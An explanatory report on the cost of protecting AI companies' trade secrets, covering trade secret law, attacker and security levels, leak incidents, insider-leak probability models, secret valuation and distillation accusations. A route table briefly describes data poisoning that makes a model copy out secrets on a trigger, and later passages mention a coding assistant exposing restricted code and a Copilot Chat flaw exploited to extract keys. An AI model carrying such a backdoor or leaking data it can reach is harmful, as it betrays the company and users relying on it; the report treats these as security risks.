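# The cost of protecting trade secrets in AI companies: leakage, contamination and lost productivity

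## What AI companies keep secret, and from whom

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Common examples are recipes, customer lists and manufacturing processes. An AI company's most valuable trade secrets are its models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training, and its training methods, which are the techniques and know-how for building better models. Competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services may want these secrets, and an employee who changes jobs can take some of them along without intending harm.

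Guarding such secrets costs money, and it slows research because locks and permissions make it harder for researchers to get to the material they work with. An AI company therefore has to decide how much protection to use, and trade secret law leaves it a good deal of room to choose.

### The legal definition

Most countries use much the same definition, because it goes back to one treaty. The TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property binds all members of the World Trade Organization. Its Article 39, in the text that the Japan Patent Office publishes, protects undisclosed information on three conditions:

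- People in the circles that normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats these conditions almost word for word. The directive gave the member states their first common definition of a trade secret after a long period of very uneven protection, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026).

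In the United States, Congress revised the federal definition of a trade secret through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The current wording, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), combines secrecy and value in one clause, but the test still has the same three elements, which the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, lists separately. The revision matters to AI companies because the information must now be unknown to people who could profit from it, whereas before it had to be unknown to "the public". A training trick that researchers at every rival company already use is therefore not a secret, even if few outsiders have heard of it.

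The definition easily covers both weights and training methods. The US list includes methods, techniques, programs and codes in any medium, and under the Ninth Circuit instruction even facts that an employee has memorised may qualify. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify, such as an AI company's record of unsuccessful training experiments. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) points out in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* that a competitor who learns what did not work saves the time and money of trying it.

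Owners do not have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the three conditions hold, but the right is weaker than a patent. The United States Code expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival that works out the same training method by itself may use or publish it, and publication ends the secret for everyone. The owner can sue only over misconduct such as theft, bribery or breach of confidence, and must prove that the information met all three conditions.

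### Why "reasonable" does not mean strictest

Of the three conditions, the one a company controls from day to day is whether it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. According to WIPO, what counts as reasonable depends on the size of the company, the type of information, its value, how long that value will last, and the risk of theft weighed against the cost of reducing it, including lost work efficiency. A start-up need not match a rich corporation's defences, though it may have to work harder to guard the one secret its whole business depends on.

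An American appeals court set out the reasoning in 1991, in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*. Rockwell, which made newspaper printing presses, accused a competitor run by one of its former employees of misappropriating drawings of replacement parts. The competitor had 100 of these drawings. Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, admitted only authorised staff, and made its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements. But the engineers and the outside machine shops that made the parts were free to copy the drawings, and tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault. A lower court dismissed the case because it found that Rockwell had not taken reasonable precautions.

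Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, reversed that decision. He reasoned that precautions have indirect costs as well as direct ones, since a ban on copying would have forced a team of Rockwell's engineers to huddle over a single drawing. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". He held that a jury could reasonably find that Rockwell had done enough, after weighing the extra security it had forgone against what that security would have cost, but he did not decide the question himself. He also warned that owners would have less reason to invest in new methods if they had to take "productivity-impairing measures" to win protection.

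WIPO reaches the same view from a manager's perspective, advising that reasonable protection is almost never the strictest. One of its hypothetical companies keeps a valuable customer database on a single computer in a locked room. To get the key, staff must explain why they need the database, wait an average of two days for a supervisor's approval, and sign an undertaking. They respond by working without the database or building a workaround that management cannot track, so the company gets less use from its secret and has less control over it.

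Meeting the legal standard preserves an AI company's right to sue, but a lawsuit is of little help once a foreign intelligence service has the file. The company may therefore have good commercial reasons to do much more than a court would require.

### Leakage, contamination and the four steps

Trade secret management deals with two risks, leakage and contamination, which WIPO describes as outbound and inbound. Leakage is a company's own secret getting out through theft, carelessness or a departing employee. Contamination is another party's secret entering the company unwanted and mixing with its own work. When a researcher takes a training recipe from one AI company to another, the old employer suffers leakage and the new one contamination. The new employer may then face a lawsuit, damages, an order to stop using the method and anything built on it, and in some cases prosecution. Much of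 this happens without malice. WIPO cites studies that found mishandling by employees to be the greatest risk to secrecy.

For leakage, WIPO recommends a plan in four steps, and follows an invented maker of tennis rackets through them.

1. Identify and value the secrets. Managers and key staff name whatever gives the company its advantage, and someone records it in a catalogue. The racket maker realises that a machine it developed has cut defects by more than 20 percent and that no competitor has anything like it.
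2. Assess the risks. For each secret the company estimates how likely a loss is and how bad it would be. The machine stands in an open part of the plant where any employee can study it, and a competitor has already questioned one of the engineers at a job interview.
3. Choose measures. The company compares the value of the secret and the level of risk with the cost of each measure, including the cost to people's work. The racket maker moves to badge-controlled access for assigned staff, trains them, and has them sign specific agreements.
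4. Monitor and react. The company watches for losses, preserves evidence, stops the leak and mends the weakness. After a worker posts a birthday photograph with the machine in the background, the racket maker bans phones from the room.

The advice is sound, but it leaves the hardest part of the third step open. As a general test, WIPO suggests that protection is sensible only if it costs less than the expected return from using the secret. This test allows too much security spending. The cost of a measure should be compared with the loss it prevents, so a secret worth $1 billion does not justify a $100 million measure that barely changes the chance of losing it. WIPO also prefers marking too many documents confidential to marking too few, because it considers some inconvenience better than losing control of something important. That inconvenience can be large in a research company, where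 people build on each other's results every day.

### Weights and training methods

The two main AI secrets differ in nearly everything that matters to the people who guard them.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the file containing a model's weights attracts thieves because it is the product of all the computing, data and research that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which are early models by today's standards. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only suitable computers and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can therefore use the model at once, without the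 developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Companies can also keep the weights on central servers, because most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for model designs, training methods, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running a finished model better or more cheaply. One method may exist at the same time as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so an attacker can get it by breaking into a laptop, copying the document or getting one of those people to talk.

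A stolen method, unlike stolen weights, does not give the thief a working model. It is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although they might sell it to someone who has them. It can give a capable rival an advantage across many later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. Anyone who had stolen it before it was published could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Other methods lose their value within weeks, because rivals find them independently or something better replaces them.

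Together, such methods account for much of the progress in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a somewhat higher figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, saying that the cost of a given level of model intelligence was falling roughly fourfold a year. A single method can be very valuable and very short. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against Chinese espionage at the time, and the sum is a round figure, not a valuation.

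Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how advanced AI might develop, compared how much data a thief would have to take to steal a model's weights or its training methods. The weights come to about 2 terabytes. For methods, Dean counted the loss of 1 kilobyte a month, about a short paragraph of text, as serious. That is a tenth of the 10 most important kilobytes from the past month's research. Dean put the difference at around a million times, but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion. At one megabyte a second, 2 terabytes take 23 days to transfer and 1 kilobyte takes a thousandth of a second. Dean also assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading US company had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory.

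These are a forecaster's working assumptions. The real figures surely differ from one company to another, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even if the kilobyte were a hundred kilobytes, a cap on outgoing data would still delay the theft of weights and do almost nothing to protect training methods. A secret can be valuable and still be small. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a company that wants to protect its methods has to protect its weights as well.

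### Attackers and security levels

The protection a company needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop those attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to training methods.

| Attacker level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Matching security level |
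|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
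| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

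The levels are thresholds on a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of those below it. The budgets understate what states can do, since a state that already owns the tools and infrastructure pays much less for one more attack than a state starting from nothing. The countries with the strongest cyber forces can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND's OC3 category covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning people with authorised access who leak by choice, under pressure or by mistake. An insider may have no budget at all, but RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though some of the measures differ.

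The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the original version, and 20 took part in the study of training methods. Neither report gives a probability for "likely". Dean adapts the scale so that a company reaches a level only if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding the matching attacker. The wording is weaker for the top level, SL5, which is a system for which one "could plausibly" claim success against most of the worst attacks.

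A company can protect different secrets at different levels. It might hold its weights at SL4 and its training methods at SL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The choice also depends on how much each level disrupts work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that SL1 and SL2 are good ordinary practice and burden staff very little, that SL3 noticeably limits how people work, and that SL4 and SL5 would probably reshape the whole organisation. Their experts disagreed sharply about whether the threat justified the expensive measures, although those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be costly, and those who stressed the cost mostly accepted that the threat was real.

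The example lab is a company invented, along with its figures, to illustrate the problem. It has 1,000 researchers, who each cost $1 million a year, or $500 an hour. It spends $5 billion a year on computing and owns one set of weights and one secret training method. A security procedure that takes each researcher an hour a week, 50 weeks a year, costs the lab $25 million a year in researchers' time. That excludes the cost of delayed experiments and of ideas that colleagues never hear about. The procedure might prevent a loss many times that size or prevent nothing, and the lab has to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

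## Estimating how likely a leak is

To judge whether a security measure is worth its cost, a company has to estimate how likely a leak would be without it. It can start from past incidents, from expert ratings, or from a model that calculates the chance of a leak from stated assumptions. But AI companies have disclosed few incidents, experts have mostly rated what attackers could do rather than how often they do it, and a model needs probabilities that nobody has measured.

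### Past incidents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights up to December 2025, but noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

Their finding now needs a qualification. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, traced the second to an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Attackers broke into the provider and ran an unauthorised job on those machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the data attackers reached in October included a few customers' unfinished model weights. UNN's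 *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, also mentions partially created models. Both accounts rely on Fireworks' own investigation, so neither confirms the other. Attackers have now reached model weights, but these were customers' unfinished models at a hosting company, not the finished weights of a leading developer.

The best-known insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom the US Department of Justice charged with stealing AI-related trade secrets to start his own company in China. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists it among several insider cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with the 2025 indictment, which alleged that he uploaded proprietary technical information and then left to found a technology company. Insiders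 already have valid credentials and know where information is kept, so they don't need to break in.

Two further cases came to light in October 2026. In the first, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer later pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but this is only partly reassuring, because a microphone in that room would have picked up plans and methods.

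The other case was an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral disputed.

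There are more leaks than public cases, and nobody knows how many more. A thief who copies information leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary, and that a skilled questioner can get a secret out of someone without their noticing. Neither kind of leak leaves a record to investigate. A company that finds a leak has reason to keep quiet because the news may alarm customers and investors.

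Discovery can also take years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. The findings of even a prompt investigation may change. According to 杨, Fireworks reported in its first notice, on 9 October, that it had seen no sign of account or model data leaking. A month later, after the second breach, its list of leaked data included billing records, fragments of datasets and the unfinished weights.

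The count can also be too high. The OpenAI case is an unproven accusation, and Cathedral presented its intrusion as research, so counting both as thefts would overstate the rate.

A short record with no known thefts is weak evidence that theft is unlikely. Suppose five companies have each guarded valuable weights for three years and detected no thefts, for a total of 15 company-years. If each company had an 18 percent chance of theft per year and every theft were detected, a record this clean would still occur about 5 percent of the time, because 0.82 to the 15th power is about 0.05. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only chances above 18 percent. If half of all thefts go undetected, that limit rises to about 36 percent.

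### Expert ratings

Experts can assess attacks that have left no public trace. For their study of training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The study lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain a method. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, and the other six are specific to training methods, mostly because people can give a method away by talking about it or leaving it on a screen.

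| Route specific to training methods | How the secret gets out |
|---|---|
| Former employees | People leave with methods in their heads and share them elsewhere, knowingly or not |
| Elicitation | Someone steers a friendly conversation, at a conference or online, towards the secret |
| External surveillance | A camera or microphone outside the building records work inside; one directional microphone on sale reaches 150 metres |
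| Internal surveillance | A hidden device records a meeting room or work area |
| Shoulder surfing | A bystander reads a researcher's screen, for example in a shared office or while travelling |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants training data that makes a model copy out secrets when it later meets a trigger |

The experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each route and each of the five attacker levels. The experts also judged how well defences would work. The researchers subtracted one score from the other to see where their draft security levels were too weak or stricter than necessary.

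A score built from yes-or-no answers mainly measures agreement among experts. If the score rises linearly from 1 to 5 with the share who answer yes, a route that 15 of 20 experts consider feasible scores 4, whether those 15 think the attack would be easy or barely possible. The score also leaves out how often anyone tries. The chance of a leak by a given route is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and feasibility concerns only the second. A score of 4 out of 5 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of a leak.

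The ratings are more useful for deciding where to look first. The experts considered several routes feasible for attackers at every level, down to the amateur with $1,000, including exposed passwords and keys, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into granting access) and attacks through outside software. These routes succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's earlier figures that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes and that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved to GitHub contain unprotected secrets. By contrast, the experts thought the two weakest attacker levels would find it much harder to tamper with hardware before it reached the company.

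In early 2025, Dean similarly suggested that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important methods from leading US companies, which is within the budget of an OC2 attacker. The incidents of October 2026 also fit the ratings, since the attackers got into Fireworks with stolen credentials and through a supplier, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through third-party software.

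The workshop participants worried most about human sources. These include bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates, but the participants put particular weight on employees who give something away by accident in casual talk, at a conference or at a party. Technical controls alone cannot prevent that. AI research has a culture of open discussion, and researchers may not know which details their employer regards as secret. At a poster session, they may also struggle to tell a stranger seeking secrets from a colleague with a technical question.

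These judgements depend on who gave them. Three participants specialised in attacks through human sources, while only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for advanced physical protection, whereas those from intelligence mostly thought it essential for defending against states. The ratings are also more than a year old. If AI agents can now get into a leading company's business systems in half a day, the 2025 scores probably understate what attackers with small budgets can do.

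A poll about a specific event by a specific date comes closer to a probability. Dean reports strong agreement among security professionals at AI security workshops that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. A company has to convert such a forecast into a yearly figure to use it. If, for illustration, it took the answer to mean an 80 percent chance over five years, the yearly chance would be about 28 percent, because a 72 percent chance of no theft each year leaves roughly a 20 percent chance of no theft in all five. This would be the chance that some company loses a model, so the figure for any single company would be lower.

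### How the nature of a secret affects its exposure

One company's secrets can differ widely in how easily they leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect the risk: complexity, access, medium and observability.

The more complex a secret is, the more information an attacker has to take. One person can memorise a trick that takes a few lines of pseudocode, but a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines. A thief would have to copy the files, which monitoring software might detect.

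Access means the number of people who need the secret for their work. A small team can keep some methods to itself, but many others are useful only if engineers across the company apply them. Each additional person could talk, make a mistake or change jobs, and has a laptop and an account that an attacker could break into.

The form a secret takes determines which of the 44 routes it can leak by. Malware can steal code but not an idea that exists only in a researcher's memory, though someone could draw that idea out in a dinner conversation. A method often exists in several forms at once, so it can still leak by other routes if a company secures only its code repository.

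Observability is how much outsiders can learn from the product itself. Rivals can detect some training tricks from a model's answers, speed or published test results, while others leave no visible trace. Most directly, a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Distillation requires no stolen files, and stricter control of Anthropic's staff would not have prevented it.

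In the example lab, whose details are all invented, the secret training method is short, all 1,000 researchers know it, and outsiders cannot see it in the finished model. The method is therefore mainly at risk of leaking through people. The weights are too large to memorise and sit on central servers, so most of the ways the lab fears its method could leak would not, on their own, give anyone the weights.

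### A model of insider leaks

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks insiders among the most significant risks to weights and other AI secrets, and cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. A short formula gives a rough estimate of how much this lowers the chance of a leak.

Let p be the chance that one person leaks the secret in a given year. The chance that this person does not leak it is 1 − p. If n people have access and each acts independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

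1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that each researcher at the example lab has a 0.05 percent chance, or 1 in 2,000, of leaking the method in a year (an invented figure). With 1,000 researchers, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.9995^1000, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one leak. If the lab limits the method to 200 people, the chance of at least one leak falls to 9.5 percent.

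| Chance per person | 1,000 people with access | 200 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% a year (invented) | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.05% a year (invented) | 39% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% at any one time (Dean's assumption) | 99% | 63% |

The table shows that both the chance of a leak and the value of restricting access depend heavily on p. If the lab's guess for p is off by a factor of ten in either direction, which is quite possible, the chance of a leak with 1,000 people could be anywhere from 5 percent to near certainty. When p is low, cutting the number of people fivefold reduces the risk almost fivefold, but when p is high, a leak remains more likely than not after the same cut.

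The last row uses an assumption from Dean, who put the share of compromised staff at a leading US company at about 0.5 percent. An employee counts as compromised if they have access to the most important recent secrets and are actively leaking them to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. Dean expected the share to peak at 1 percent in 2026, when about 2,000 people would have such access, so about 20 of them would be compromised. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company then limits access to about 200 people, and one spy remains among them until August 2027.

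Dean's 0.5 percent is the share of staff compromised at any one time, not a yearly rate, so the 99 percent in the table is the chance that at least one compromised person is working at the company on a given day. The yearly rate depends on how long compromised people stay undetected. If they went undetected for five years on average, a steady share of 0.5 percent would mean that about 0.1 percent of staff became compromised each year. The chance of at least one newly compromised person in a year would then be 63 percent with 1,000 people and 18 percent with 200.

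The chance of a new leaker is the better guide to the risk for an existing method, because a company can lose that method to a given rival only once. The daily figure matters more for a company that develops important methods every month, since a single spy may leak each new one for as long as they remain there.

The 0.5 percent estimate rests on little evidence. Dean considered it roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. That rate implies about five spies. The historical count is too low because it includes only spies who later became known, but the bomb may also have attracted more espionage than a commercial laboratory does. The 0.5 percent figure also excludes employees who leak by accident or take a method to a new job, which is much of what worried RAND's experts.

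### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that one person's leak is unrelated to anyone else's. In practice, a foreign recruitment campaign or a rival that hires away a whole team can raise many people's chances of leaking in the same year. Suppose, using invented figures, that each researcher at the example lab has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking in nine years out of ten and a 0.41 percent chance in the tenth, which still averages 0.05 percent. The chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people is then 9.5 percent in a normal year and 98 percent in a bad one. The average across years is 18 percent, less than half of the original 39 percent, because the same average number of leakers is concentrated in fewer years.

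Clustering also reduces the benefit of restricting access. Limiting access to 200 people lowers the average chance of a leak by 11 percentage points, to 7 percent, compared with a reduction of 30 points under the simple formula. A lab that ignored clustering would therefore overvalue the restriction if it cared only about whether any leak occurred.

Leaks at different companies are not independent either. Greig reports that the attackers who broke into one cloud provider reached Fireworks, and that Notion, which makes workplace software, learned that the attackers might have reached its customers' data too. Companies that share a supplier can all have leaks in the same year, so 15 company-years may provide less evidence than 15 independent observations.

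Assuming that everyone has the same p has little effect on the overall estimate but makes it much less useful for deciding who should have access. Suppose that 50 well-known researchers at the example lab each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the method, because rivals try to hire them and they speak at conferences, while the other 950 people each have a chance of about 0.026 percent. These numbers are also invented. The average is still 0.05 percent and the chance of a leak still 39 percent. If the lab now restricts the method to 200 people, including all 50 well-known researchers, the chance falls only to 25 percent. If all 200 came from the other 950, it would fall to 5 percent, but the well-known researchers may be the people who most need the method.

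The people who keep access may also become more attractive targets. If an attacker directed the same total effort at 200 people instead of 1,000, and each person's chance of leaking rose fivefold to 0.25 percent, the chance of a leak would return to 39 percent. This is an extreme case, because careless leaks would not increase fivefold and a company can supervise 200 people more closely. Dean assumed that greater espionage and tighter controls would roughly offset each other, leaving the share of compromised staff about constant.

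Counting only the people on an access list can underestimate n. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal restricted methods to employees who don't have permission to see them. A lab that limits a method to 200 people but lets a company-wide assistant read the code may be sharing it with all 1,000 employees. In 2025, researchers also found a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and keys from private repositories.

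The formula covers only leaks through people with access. If q is the yearly chance of a leak by any other route, such as a supplier's breach, and is independent of the insider risk, the total chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. With an invented q of 10 percent, the example lab's chance of losing its method in a year is 45 percent when 1,000 people know it and 19 percent when 200 do. Restricting access cannot bring the total below 10 percent, so to go lower the lab has to spend on the other routes.

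## Estimating what a leak would cost

To calculate the expected loss from a leak, a company has to estimate the damage as well as the probability. This is difficult because trade secrets are rarely sold, so there are few past prices to compare with. WIPO still recommends making an estimate, even an inexact one, because without it a company cannot tell whether an expensive protective measure is worth buying.

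### Three ways to value a secret

WIPO describes three valuation methods, all of which also apply to patents and other intellectual property.

The cost method adds up what the owner spent to create the secret, or would have to spend to create it again, and adjusts for obsolescence. It is useful for new technology that earns nothing yet, but it measures past spending. In AI research, large budgets can often produce many failures and then one discovery worth far more than everything spent, and WIPO considers the method a bad fit for experimental research of this kind.

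The market method estimates a secret's value from the price of something comparable. This is simple if a similar licensing deal exists, but most secrets are unique, and companies rarely license a trade secret on its own. For a training method, the nearest thing to a market price may be the pay a rival offers to someone who knows it, although that pay is also for the person's future work.

The income method projects the extra revenue or savings that the secret will bring over its remaining useful life, subtracts the investment it requires, and discounts the result to its present value. This method suits leaks best because a leak reduces future income. WIPO cautions that the usual calculation does not treat leakage or independent development by a competitor as separate risks, on the assumption that the discount rate and the estimated probability of success already account for them. To estimate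 the cost of a leak, a company has to model both risks explicitly.

An estimate of a leak's cost also has to leave out the gains that would survive the leak. Suppose a training method saves the example lab 10 percent of its $5 billion computing budget, or $500 million a year (all invented figures). After a leak, the lab can still use the method and save the $500 million. It loses only the income that depended on rivals not having the method, such as sales to customers who chose its models because they were better or cheaper than anyone else's.

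### Why the price of a training run misleads

When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has the original file and does not have to train the model again, but loses sales to whoever can now offer the same model. Those sales may be worth many times the training cost or almost nothing. Reported training costs, such as the $78 million for GPT-4, are therefore a poor measure of what stolen weights are worth, although they are among the few public figures.

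The training cost is closer to what the thief saves, but it is an incomplete measure even of that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That is about 90 times as much, although the hardware also served other projects. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it also leaves out the true cost of the data that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek took from American models.

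The cost of matching an existing model also falls quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $67 million to match after one year and $22 million after two, even if chip prices didn't fall. Someone who steals a two-year-old model therefore saves much less than its owner paid to train it.

### What determines the loss

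The loss depends heavily on who gets the secret. A criminal group that can run one copy of a stolen model may do a lot of damage with it, but it cannot serve millions of customers without data centres, so it may take little business from the owner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the value of a stolen training method varies more from one recipient to another than the value of stolen weights, because applying a method takes more resources than running a finished model. Even a thief with fewer resources might use a method to close one particular gap.

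The cost of a leak also depends on transferability, meaning how easily the method carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. A trick that speeds up only one company's custom chips is of little use to a rival with different chips. A general training method may be useful to every large developer for several generations of models, so more rivals have reason to want it and each can do more with it.

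Shelf life is how long a secret gives its owner an advantage before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a range from weeks to possibly years, but no typical figure.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of overall progress give a rough idea of how quickly secrets lose their value. RAND's study of training methods reported a roughly threefold gain in computing efficiency each year, while Bengio and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, give a range of two to six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure progress more directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold a year, but the paper describes this approach as quite unreliable because there were so few data.

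These rates give an estimate of what a lead is worth. If efficiency triples every year, a rival whose methods are six months behind needs about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as much computing to reach the same result. The multiple is 1.4 if efficiency doubles every year, 2.4 if it grows sixfold and 3.2 if it grows tenfold. Stealing all six months of methods would save the rival this extra computing, while stealing a single method would normally save less.

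Individual methods can also differ greatly from the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that replacing the LSTM, an older design for processing text, with the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 levels of computing, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A company with a hundred secret methods may therefore have two or three that matter a great deal and many that are hardly worth guarding.

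The same study found that the gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate had put progress over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, but the study found that the gain for very small training runs could be as little as 20-fold, or about 35 percent a year. A thief with little computing power may therefore gain much less from the same method than a large rival would. The evidence concerns pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and may not apply to the reinforcement learning that follows.

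Weights also become outdated because developers keep training larger models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine the threefold gain from methods with roughly fivefold yearly growth in training computing, which would give new leading models about 15 times as much effective computing after a year and nearly four times as much after six months. A stolen model would still work, but the thief would lose customers who want the best model unless the thief could steal its successor too.

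### What rivals can get without theft

A leak costs the owner only the value it would have kept without the leak, which may be less than the secret's full value because competitors might have learned the secret lawfully anyway. WIPO points out that independent discovery and reverse engineering become more likely as the technological gap between owner and competitor narrows, and that new tools can make rediscovery cheaper. A competitor that rediscovers the method might also patent it and try to stop the original owner from using it, though many countries have an exception for prior users.

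AI companies also face distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but in 2026 American companies accused Chinese competitors of using it on a very large scale without permission. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI said Chinese developers were moving beyond copying a model's written reasoning to longer procedures that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly.

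Anthropic has published the most numbers. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) broke down the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three companies. In June, Anthropic sent a letter to two US senators, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) widened the accusation to seven companies. The September figures below are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

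| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Up to February | February |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
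| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | September |

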